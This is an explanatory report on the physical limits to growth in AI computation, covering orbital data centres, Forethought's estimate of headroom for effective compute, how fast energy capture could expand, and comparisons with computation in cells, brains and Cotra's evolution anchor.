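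SpaceX's prediction therefore requires very cheap rockets and satellites that cost no more to build than the data-centre buildings and power equipment they replace. The company has one advantage over Google because it would launch its satellites at cost, without paying a profit margin.

A better argument for orbit is that it could provide power sooner. Chips make up much of the cost of a data centre and lose value quickly, so a company whose site must wait five years for a grid connection might pay extra for power in orbit. This argument holds only if rockets are available sooner than turbines and transmission lines.

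### Radiation, repair and chip lifetime

Charged particles from space can gradually damage a chip or instantly flip one of its bits. Google tested its Trillium AI chip for both effects in a proton beam. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip in the planned orbit would receive about 750 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) in five years. The chip's high-bandwidth memory first showed irregularities after 2,000 rad, and no part failed permanently even at 15,000. Maxwell reports that Google later repeated some of the tests because the original setup had given the chip more shielding than the satellites would.

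Errors are a bigger problem than permanent damage, at least for training. In the published tests, a calculation silently went wrong about once for every 17 rad. At 150 rad a year, each chip would make such an error about nine times a year. For a chatbot giving one answer a second, that is a tolerable one error in roughly 3 million answers. A training run on 10,000 chips would suffer one error about every six minutes, and each could spread to the rest of the model. The memory also produced errors that its protective codes could detect but not correct, about once for every 44 rad. These would halt a run on 10,000 chips about every 15 minutes. Better software might handle these errors, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effects on training need further study.

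SpaceX promised "little operating or maintenance costs" in its application, as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*. Technicians can replace failed chips cheaply on the ground, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spares. If 5% of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a satellite would have lost 23% of its chips by the end of a five-year life, and an average of about 12% would be out of service over that period.

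A satellite's five-year life is not much of a handicap while chips are improving fast. With efficiency rising 35% a year, new chips would do about 4.5 times as much work per joule as those launched five years earlier. But a company on the ground could replace its chips and keep its building and power connection, while a satellite operator would also have to launch new panels and radiators.

### Debris and re-entry

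A million satellites would greatly increase the risk of collisions, and the fragments could destroy other satellites. The danger lasts longer at higher altitudes, where thinner air takes longer to bring down dead satellites and debris. According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), SpaceX must give the FCC a further plan for disposing of satellites above 600 kilometres, a requirement that affects four of the six altitude bands in its application. Google's satellites would also have to avoid hitting each other while flying 100 to 200 metres apart.

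If satellites last five years, 200,000 satellites from a constellation of a million would re-enter the atmosphere each year, or about 550 a day. At 3 tonnes each, that is 600,000 tonnes a year. The Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space, asked the FCC to review the effects of so many re-entries. The American Astronomical Society objected that the satellites would interfere with observations of the night sky. Marcia Smith reports that the FCC replied that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction.

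### Which limits remain in orbit

Computing in orbit needs no land or grid connection. A steady gigawatt of solar power requires at least 20 square kilometres of panels on the ground, plus batteries for the night, but less than 4 square kilometres and very little storage in a dawn-dusk orbit.

Satellites must keep a safe distance from one another, so low orbit has much less room than these figures might suggest. Google expects the low dawn-dusk orbits to hold terawatts of computing. Even 10 TW would be only 2% of 510 TW, the heat that would add one watt to each square metre of the Earth's surface. Computation far beyond what the Earth can cool would have to go into higher orbits or beyond Earth orbit, and rockets can carry less there on each trip.

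Satellites also need the same chips as data centres on the ground, and these chips perform no more operations per joule in orbit than on Earth. The chips require the same wafers, memory and EUV machines wherever they are used. The EUV machines could support at most about 191 GW of new AI chips in 2030. Putting all of those chips in orbit would take about 19,000 Starship launches in a year, more than a hundred times the average rate in Google's projection.

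## Forethought's estimate of the distance to the limits

In March 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated how far AI could progress before physical limits stopped it. Forethought called the estimate a rough research note and asked for feedback. The estimate combines how much energy people could capture, how much of it could go to AI, and how many operations chips could perform with each joule. It also accounts for improvements in software, which let developers do more with the same computation.

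### Effective compute and the three feedback loops

Forethought measures all of these gains in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better software. If a new training method produces the same model with a tenth of the FLOP, effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that the effective compute used to develop AI has been growing about tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the physical computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, so better software would account for the remaining factor of about two.

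To illustrate the effect of such growth, Forethought cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI to run, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast.

The note describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves something that then makes better AI possible.

| Feedback loop | What AI would improve | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) |
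|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, training data and the use of computation when models run | 12 |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | 6 |
| Chip production | The number of chips, and the energy to run them | 5 on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's energy |

Because the gains multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Software alone could raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, and better chips would bring the total to 18. Adding more chips would bring it to 23 using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all the Sun's energy. These estimates don't imply any particular speed, and Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before AI reached the limits.

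If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, growing by the 23 orders of magnitude would take 23 years. But the tenfold rate is for AI development, where training runs have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. If world computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and better software doubles the effective compute from a given capacity each year, effective compute grows fivefold a year, and the same growth takes 33 years.

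### The hardware factors

The 5 orders of magnitude for chip production on Earth come from two factors. Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold, to 10–30%. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two factors gives a possible increase of about 300,000-fold.

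The first factor, the possible growth in AI's share of the world's electricity, has shrunk since then. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used around 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. By September 2026 it was using about 33 GW on average, or roughly 1%, so its share can now rise only 10- to 30-fold before it reaches the same level.

The second factor looks too high. People use about 20 TW of energy, and 3,000 times that is 60,000 TW, or half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. He expects a good panel in a sunny place to deliver about 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night. At that rate, panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, a tenth of Forethought's figure.

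Forethought's total survives this correction because AI would need only part of the energy:

- 0.1–0.3% of 3,200 GW = 3–10 GW for AI at the start
- 3–10 GW × 300,000 = about 1,000–3,000 TW

Panels on all land could supply this 1,000–3,000 TW if AI took between a sixth and a half of their output. The note doesn't cover heat, however. Adding 510 TW of new heat would add one watt to each square metre of the Earth's surface, so 1,000–3,000 TW would add about two to six watts if all of it were new heat. Well-sited panels would add much less.

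Materials could also run short. By Binder's figures, 1,000 TW of his lightweight solar design would need 884 million tonnes of copper. Known resources are 1,500 million tonnes, which would run out at about 1,700 TW, with panels on little more than a quarter of the land. Demand for iodine and caesium would exceed current reserves at only about 100 TW. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater, use panels without caesium and replace some of the copper with aluminium, so these shortages would probably raise costs before they stopped growth.

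The further 9 orders of magnitude from the Sun are sound as physics. Sunlight at the Earth's distance carries 1,360 watts per square metre, so the Sun's whole output is:

- 4π × (1.5 × 10^11 m)² × 1,360 W/m² = 3.8 × 10^26 W

The billionfold increase over 60,000 TW in Forethought's estimate would take about a sixth of the Sun's total power output. Capturing that much power would require a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun.

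Forethought's figures for chip technology, 10^13 FLOP per joule today and 3 × 10^19 near Landauer's limit, are both somewhat high. The eight-chip server that Binder describes in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* performs 3 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second and draws about 12 kilowatts, which works out to 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The limit for conventional circuits is closer to 3 × 10^18. These two lower figures are 6.1 orders of magnitude apart, so Forethought's estimate of 6 is about right for conventional computing.

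### The software factor

The 12 orders of magnitude for software are by far the least certain part of the estimate. Forethought estimates that a human brain does 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning, based on 30 years at 10^15 FLOP per second. It assumes that GPT-6, still a future model when the note appeared, would take 10^29 FLOP to train. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

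Forethought then argues that the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Biology also constrains the brain, and people can share what they know only through language. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden had earlier estimated that removing such limits would gain 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the first 5 orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

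The first step depends heavily on the assumption that matching a person with current software takes 10^29 FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If a model of that size could learn as much as a person, the gap between software and the brain would be only 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint would fall from 12 to about 10. How much computation the brain does is also uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* cites an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

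The second step is weaker still. One way to judge it is to work out what it implies about the computation needed to train a machine to human level:

- 10^29 / 10^12 = 10^17 FLOP at the midpoint
- 10^17 / 10^15 FLOP per second = 100 seconds on one H100

That is enough to train a model with 100 million parameters, about the size of the language models of 2018, on 170 million tokens. Training would take a tenth of a second at the top of Forethought's range and 28 hours at the bottom.

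Physics doesn't rule this out, but the software limit rests on people's judgement of how much better learning could become, whereas Landauer's principle gives a minimum that experimenters have tested. A critic of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which uses the same range in a 40-page model, wrote on the forum LessWrong that its apparent rigour was "quite disproportionate to the solidity of its epistemic justification". The criticism also applies to the totals of 18, 23 and 32, since each includes the 12 from software, but not to the hardware figures.

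### How long growth could last

Forethought's 6 orders of magnitude from chip technology and 5 from chip production on Earth make 11 for hardware. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year:

- log10(2.5) = 0.398 orders of magnitude a year
- 11 / 0.398 = 28 years

Counting from March 2025, when the note appeared, growth would have to slow by about 2053. A more modest pair of assumptions is that AI takes 30% of today's electricity supply and that its chips reach the CMOS limit. Starting from 0.2% of electricity, the middle of Forethought's range:

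- 30% / 0.2% = 150-fold, or 2.2 orders of magnitude
- CMOS limit: 200-fold, or 2.3 orders of magnitude
- (2.2 + 2.3) / 0.398 = 11 years

That takes growth from March 2025 to about 2036.

The table below compares each ceiling with the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, about 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s. All figures are for 8-bit operations, for which the CMOS limit is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule.

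| Assumption | Power (TW) | FLOP per joule | FLOP/s | Years away at 2.5-fold a year | Years away if capacity doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of today's electricity, best chips of 2026 | 0.97 | 10^13 | 10^25 | 5 | 14 |
| 30% of today's electricity, CMOS limit | 0.97 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 10^27 | 10 | 28 |
| One watt of heat per square metre, CMOS limit | 510 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^29 | 17 | 46 |
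| Solar panels on all land, CMOS limit | 6,000 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^30 | 20 | 53 |
| Solar panels on all land, near Landauer's limit | 6,000 | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^35 | 31 | 82 |
| The Sun's whole output, near Landauer's limit | 3.8 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^19 | 10^46 | 58 | 154 |

With today's overheads for cooling and other equipment, every ceiling would be 2.5 times lower, and computation would reach it one year sooner at the faster growth rate and two or three years sooner at the slower one.

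Growth of 2.5-fold a year therefore cannot last the century on Earth with conventional computing. It would end in the late 2050s even if solar panels covered every continent, all their output went to AI, and chips came close to Landauer's limit. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add only 27 years. Reversible computing could raise these limits, but each thousandfold gain in efficiency would extend growth by just seven and a half years.

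Slower growth changes the date much more. If capacity grew 1.6-fold a year, it would take until about 2080 to grow by Forethought's 11 orders of magnitude. Growth in chip sales might slow to that rate once AI uses nearly all the EUV machines. If capacity doubled every two years, it would take until about 2100.

### How fast energy capture could grow

The higher ceilings matter only if industry can build the power supply in time. If AI's power use keeps doubling every year or so, AI will need 30% of today's electricity by about 2031. To sustain that pace for long after that, the world would have to roughly double its total electricity supply every year.

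AI's power use has been growing by almost 90% a year. World energy use has never grown nearly that fast. The physicist Thomas Murphy shows in *Limits to economic growth* that it typically grew by 2–3% a year over the past century, a rate of about tenfold per century. Even *Explosive growth from AI automation* considers economic growth of only around 30% a year. Individual technologies have spread much faster than energy use has grown. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years.

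Faster expansion would require machines that can build more machines without human workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast this expansion could be from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and machinery used to make aluminium. Binder replaces human labour with robots and computers, assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, and calculates that it would double in about a year with the production methods of 2017. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

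Electricity generation is one of the slowest parts of the economy to expand because power plants need so much equipment. In Binder's simulation of the transition, it takes about four years to double after AI becomes able to do all human work, and another two to double again. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would then grow more slowly, doubling in closer to two years than one.

The reason is that panels take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If a panel takes ten days to do so, a fleet of such panels can grow by at most 10% a day, even if all its output goes into making more panels. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder estimates that a power sector built from today's solar technology would take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, including energy used throughout the supply chain. Solar power could therefore double no faster than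 about every 13 months. Other bottlenecks lengthen the minimum doubling time to about 17 months for the economy as a whole.

Binder thinks a simpler design could do far better. Today's panels contain a lot of glass and metal so that they can last for decades, but they wouldn't need to last that long in an economy that doubles every few months. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and would last one year. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. After including the factories and the time needed to build them, Binder estimates that the system's capacity could double in 16 days.

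Today's electricity supply would have to double 10.9 times to reach the 6,000 TW that panels on all land could provide.

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Time to reach 6,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use over the past century | 30 years | 330 years |
| Recent growth in solar panels | 2 years | 22 years |
| Fully automated economy using today's solar technology | 17 months | 16 years |
| Binder's lightweight solar system | 16 days | 6 months |

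The estimate in the second row is optimistic because solar panels supply only a small part of today's electricity, so they would have to double several more times. The third row leaves out the slow start in Binder's simulation, which would add about three years.

The last row is a theoretical limit rather than a forecast. Many of the figures describe equipment that nobody has built, and Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help develop the design and size the factories. His panels need a new type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and the catalyst in his batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, when it would have to last a year. Covering all land would take about 164 billion tonnes of iron, compared with known resources of at least 260 billion, and because the catalyst's lifetime is so short, industry would have to recycle nearly all of that iron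 every year.

Binder acknowledges that production of complex goods such as robots and chips might be harder to expand than energy production. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggested that advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could spend much more on them, but he said he had not investigated the question in detail. The slow growth in EUV machines supports the reader's view, at least for the first few doublings.

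Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls it plausible that AI could automate AI research and improve very quickly, but questions whether a shortage of skilled workers is the main limit on new physical technology. If the time needed for experiments or testing matters more, millions of AI engineers might still take years to make Binder's one-year panel work.

According to Binder, most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to economic growth. He argues that they are implicitly predicting that AI will not fully automate the economy. Some economists, such as Trammell and Korinek, agree that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth, but automating research alone might not. For energy, the important question is therefore when robots can do physical work, which could be well after AI can do most office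 work.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, by the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath, rejects explosive growth. He argues that real computers can never reach Landauer's limit, that greater efficiency leads people to use more computation, and that faster growth consumes more materials. Each point has some merit, but he doesn't calculate how close any of the limits is. Computers could use a thousand times as much energy as Landauer's limit requires and still be thousands of times more efficient than they are now. He adds that finding the most efficient possible AI is probably a problem no computer can solve. Even if he is right, engineers can keep improving efficiency without finding the best design.

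Murphy's more concrete objection is that fossil fuels, which made most past growth possible, are a one-time store, and that growth in energy use has already been weakening for 50 years. He expects energy use to peak and then decline, possibly within decades. He doesn't account for machines that can reproduce themselves, so his argument is strongest if full automation comes late or never.

Even if energy use keeps growing as it did in the past century, it will reach only about 100 TW in 2100. If AI then used 30% of that and its chips had reached the CMOS limit:

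- 30 × 10^12 W × 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule = 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP/s
- 3.6 × 10^28 / (8 × 10^22) = 450,000 times the capacity of September 2026

That is 19 doublings in 73 years, or one about every four years on average. At the recent pace, AI computation would double 19 times by about 2041.

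## Computation in living things compared with the limits on machines

Living things process information too. Bacteria copy genes and exchange chemical signals, and brains turn sights and sounds into movement. Biospheric computation is the total of this information processing across all living things. Some researchers have estimated this total to compare machines with nature, and others to guess how much computation it takes to produce intelligence.

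The estimates span 15 orders of magnitude, mainly because researchers count different things.

| What living things do | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Transcribe DNA, if all of it were transcribed at once | 10^39 bases |
| Make and break chemical bonds | 10^33 to 10^35 bonds |
| Build proteins | 2 × 10^30 amino acids |
| Copy DNA | 3 × 10^29 bases |
| Process nerve signals in tiny worms | 10^25 FLOP |
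| Process nerve signals in human brains | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Send signals between microbes | 2 × 10^24 bits |

The world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10^22 16-bit operations a second in September 2026, fewer than any number in the table. But a base, a bond and a FLOP are so different that the gap means little unless we know where each number comes from.

### Transcribing DNA

DNA is a long chain of chemical units called bases. To use a gene, a cell transcribes it, copying its bases into a related molecule, RNA. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) multiplied the number of cells in each main group of organisms by the average length of their DNA. Bacteria and similar microbes have about 5 × 10^30 cells with 3.2 million bases each. Plants have far fewer cells but about 6 billion bases in each, so they hold more than twice as much DNA.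 The total for all life came to 5.3 × 10^37 bases, give or take about two-thirds.

The enzyme that transcribes DNA moves along it at around 30 bases a second:

- 5.3 × 10^37 × 30 = 1.6 × 10^39 bases per second

Landenmark and colleagues give this as the rate if all DNA were being transcribed, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the actual share. In laboratory *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, about a quarter of the genes are active at body temperature, and the researchers expect the share to be much lower in nature. In their abstract, they claim only that the rate exceeds 10^24.

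An energy calculation shows that 10^39 is impossible. Cells pay for most of their work with a small molecule called ATP, which releases about 8 × 10^-20 joules when it splits, according to Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*. Adding one base to a strand of RNA takes one or two of these molecules, or roughly 10^-19 joules:

- 1.6 × 10^39 × 10^-19 J = 1.6 × 10^20 W
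- 1.6 × 10^20 / (1.2 × 10^17 W of sunlight absorbed by the Earth) = about 1,300

Transcribing all DNA at once would therefore take over a thousand times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Plants and other organisms that live on light capture only about 10^14 watts of it:

- 10^14 W / 10^-19 J = 10^33 bases per second

Even if life used all its energy for transcription, it could transcribe fewer than one base in a million at any one time. A simpler flaw in the figure of 10^39 is that it multiplies the number of bases by the speed of one enzyme. This assumes a separate enzyme on every base, but each enzyme covers a few dozen bases.

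Kempes and colleagues give more realistic rates for protein synthesis and DNA copying. Assuming that the world's bacteria grow as slowly as the slowest known ones, they estimate that the biosphere adds 1.9 × 10^30 amino acids to proteins and copies 2.5 × 10^29 DNA bases each second. Based on their figures for the energy of each step, the two processes together use about 0.8 TW, less than 1% of the power that photosynthesis captures. The rates could still be wrong by orders of magnitude, because the sizes and growth rates of most of the world's microbes are not well known.

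### Chemical bonds

A broader definition of computation includes every chemical change that serves some function in an organism. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, call each such change a "bio-op" and treat it as the making or breaking of one chemical bond. They estimate that photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, and divide this by the energy of a bond, about 10^-20 to 10^-19 joules. This gives 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops a second, or 10^50 to 10^52 over the four billion years of life on Earth.

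Lloyd and Reilly were checking an earlier estimate by Philip Kurian, whose lower and upper bounds were almost twenty orders of magnitude apart. Kurian's lower bound counted certain photons in protein fibres inside cells. His upper bound assumed that organisms could use all the energy in their mass (E = mc²) for computing. Lloyd and Reilly's range falls between the two and has a firmer basis because it starts from the energy organisms actually use.

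Their comparison with computers is less convincing. They estimate that the cells of one human body perform 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops a second, about as many operations as all the world's digital processors. By their own assumptions, the body uses 100 watts and spends 1–10% of it on bio-ops, which gives only 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20. They also set the smallest event in a cell against a complete operation on a chip, which takes thousands of transistor switches. An H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, and about a tenth of them switch:

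- 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s × 15,000 = 6 × 10^26 switches per second

Counted this way, the world's AI chips perform tens of thousands of times as many elementary steps as Lloyd and Reilly's highest figure for a human body. The biosphere still performs more than a million times as many as the chips.

Lloyd and Reilly also argue that cells use energy far more efficiently than computers do, partly on the grounds that American data centres draw about half a terawatt. That is roughly the average output of all US power plants. But data centres worldwide drew an average of only about 55 GW in 2025.

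The total for the biosphere is close to what machines might one day achieve. A computer near Landauer's limit that added one watt of heat to each square metre of the Earth could perform about 10^34 operations a second. The two numbers are similar because each comes from dividing a few hundred terawatts by the energy of a very small physical step. Sunlight can power around 10^34 molecular events a second on one planet, but those events are not necessarily useful computation, because a bond in a growing leaf counts as much toward the total as one in a brain.

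### Signals between microbes

Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, counted only the information that organisms send to one another. They considered microbes in biofilms, the slimy layers in which many bacteria live, and multiplied four numbers:

- 7 × 10^29 microbes live in biofilms
- each can signal to about 6 immediate neighbours
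- about 0.4% are signalling at any moment, because 40% are active and those signal 1% of the time
- each pair exchanges about 10^-4 bits a second

The product is 1.7 × 10^24 bits a second. The last two numbers are the least certain. Some studies of *E. coli* found rates near 10^-2 bits a second, which would raise the total a hundredfold. Lingam and colleagues leave out signals between the cells of plants and animals, so they regard their figure as a lower bound.

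They then compare it with internet traffic, which was 3.8 × 10^14 bits a second in 2017 and was growing by 26% a year. At that rate traffic grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 4.3 years:

- 1.7 × 10^24 / (3.8 × 10^14) = 4.5 × 10^9
- ln(4.5 × 10^9) × 4.3 years = 96 years

Internet traffic would thus overtake the microbes in 2113. Lingam and colleagues warn that growth may not continue for so long, but the date would say little about AI even if it did. A model can do an enormous amount of arithmetic to produce a few words, and only the words cross the internet. The traffic between chips inside a data centre doesn't appear in the figures either. If each of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents can send 400 gigabits a second to other chips:

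- 4 × 10^7 × 4 × 10^11 = 1.6 × 10^19 bits per second

This is about 40,000 times the internet traffic of 2017. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass the microbes' total in about 2039. Neither year would mark any particular change in AI.

### How close cells come to Landauer's limit

Cells are a better guide to the energy efficiency of computation than to its quantity. Kempes and colleagues compared the energy that cells use to build proteins and copy DNA with the physical minimum for the same tasks. A ribosome builds a protein by adding one of 20 kinds of amino acid to a chain at each step. A generalised form of Landauer's principle puts the minimum energy for fixing a choice among 20 equally likely options at kT ln 20, or 1.2 × 10^-20 joules. The ribosome uses four molecules of ATP for each amino acid. Copying DNA uses twelve for each base, although it fixes a choice among only four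 options.

| Step | Energy used (joules) | Minimum (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome adds one amino acid | 3.2 × 10^-19 | 1.2 × 10^-20 | 26 |
| Cell copies one base of DNA | 9.5 × 10^-19 | 5.7 × 10^-21 | 165 |
| H100 performs one 8-bit operation | 3.6 × 10^-13 | 3.3 × 10^-20 | 10 million |

The chip's minimum uses Forethought's assumption that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits.

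The ribosome may be even closer to its limit than the ratio of 26 suggests, because Kempes and colleagues count only the work of putting the amino acids in order. The ribosome must also pull them out of the surrounding liquid, which raises the minimum. Whole cells are slightly less efficient than the ribosome. In large bacteria, yeast and mammals, the energy used per amino acid is close to that of the ribosome alone, but the smallest bacteria use so much energy replacing damaged proteins that each useful amino acid takes over ten times as much as in the largest bacteria.

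Ribosomes therefore show that a machine can work within a factor of 30 of Landauer's limit at ordinary temperatures, and no computer chip has come close to this. Each ribosome is slow, adding about 20 amino acids a second, while a Rubin chip's clock ticks 2.4 billion times a second. Working slowly saves energy, as it does in adiabatic circuits, and cells make up for the low speed by running many ribosomes at once.

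A ribosome can only build proteins, however. Synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, do something closer to an AI model's work and are much less efficient. Kempes and colleagues cite an estimate that synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the Landauer minimum, a range that includes the H100's ratio of 10 million.

### Human brains

The most careful estimate of the brain's computing power is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can, given the right software. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s, the 16-bit speed of one H100, is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

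The method he trusts most starts from the signals that pass through synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives the steps:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signal per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second
- 10^13 to 10^15 signals × 1 to 100 FLOP to model each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The number of FLOP per signal is the hardest part to justify. One FLOP is enough if a signal only adds to or subtracts from the receiving cell's activity, and the higher figure allows for complications. Carlsmith thinks learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling probably fit within the same range, because most of them are slower or less precise.

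Another method scales up from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion in the retina takes the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, nerve cells or something else, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light, and neural networks that predict its signals more accurately imply 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's work requires.

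Landauer's principle can provide an upper bound on the brain's computation. A brain uses about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second at body temperature. If each FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain can do no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that a computer would need more than that to match the brain.

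All these numbers describe how much computation would be enough, which may be more than is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many can span the river but not whether fewer would do. He also avoids calling any figure the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, because a brain doesn't work by floating-point arithmetic and "equivalent" could mean several things.

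With 8 billion people, his central figure gives:

- 8 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s
- 8 × 10^24 / (4 × 10^22) = 200 times the AI capacity of September 2026

If the computing capacity of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it would match that of all human brains in mid-2032, based on the central estimate for a brain. The date would be 2027 if one brain is equivalent to only 10^13 FLOP/s, and 2037 if it is equivalent to 10^17. If AI capacity doubled every two years instead, it would reach the central estimate around the start of 2042. Human brains together use about 160 GW, five times AI's average power consumption in 2026.

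A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 35 times as many as an H100 at 16 bits. The estimated limit for CMOS chips is almost six times the brain's figure, so they could in principle become more efficient than the brain. However, the brain is less efficient than an H100 at the low end of Carlsmith's range, and well above the CMOS limit at the high end.

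The match in 2032 would be in hardware alone. By the central figure, today's chips already have the raw speed of 40 million brains, but they don't do the work of 40 million people. A computer's abilities also depend on its memory and software. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it.

### The evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to create such software by training a transformative model with the methods of the time. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which also published Carlsmith's report. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as a proof of concept. If some amount of computation "trained" the human brain, the same amount should be able to train a general intelligence.

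Cotra's answer depended on what counts as the brain's training. If it is one person's childhood and youth, the answer is about 10^24 FLOP, the figure that Forethought also uses. At the other extreme, training includes everything that nervous systems have done since they first appeared. This is the evolution anchor:

- nerve cells have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds
- about 10^21 animals were alive at any one time
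- the typical animal performed about 10^4 FLOP/s
- 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a worm often too small to see. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. Cotra chose nematodes because they are so numerous that their nervous systems together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than all human brains, and because there were no humans for most of the past 600 million years.

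Cotra's estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s is compatible with the energy available, unlike the figure of 10^39 for DNA. At the human brain's efficiency, it would take 0.2 TW, or about 0.2% of the energy that photosynthesis captures. But Cotra acknowledged that she had not examined her inputs closely. She noted that early animals had so few nerve cells that simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

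Machines would need very different lengths of time to perform 10^41 FLOP:

- World stock of January 2026: 10^41 / (1.5 × 10^22) = 6.7 × 10^18 seconds, or 2 × 10^11 years
- One watt of heat per square metre, chips at the CMOS limit: 10^41 / (2.4 × 10^30) = 4.2 × 10^10 seconds, or 1,300 years
- One watt of heat per square metre, chips near Landauer's limit: 10^41 / (1.5 × 10^34) = 6.7 × 10^6 seconds, or about 80 days

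The speeds are for 16-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit operations respectively, a difference that matters little on this scale. The first duration is about 15 times the age of the universe.

Conventional chips could not realistically perform that much computation on Earth this century. Even if chips at the CMOS limit started today and ran until 2100, they would have to release about 18 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface to finish. This would warm the Earth by more than 5 °C, before counting feedbacks. Chips near Landauer's limit could do the same work in a few months while releasing one watt per square metre, but nobody knows how to build them.

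### Whether evolution is a good guide

Some critics think that 10^41 is too low. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) points out that nerve cells respond to what an animal sees and touches, so rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' surroundings. He compares this with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that is useless without a simulated board. He doesn't know how detailed the surroundings would have to be. They might be as simple as the video game Minecraft, which runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or as complicated as the real Earth.

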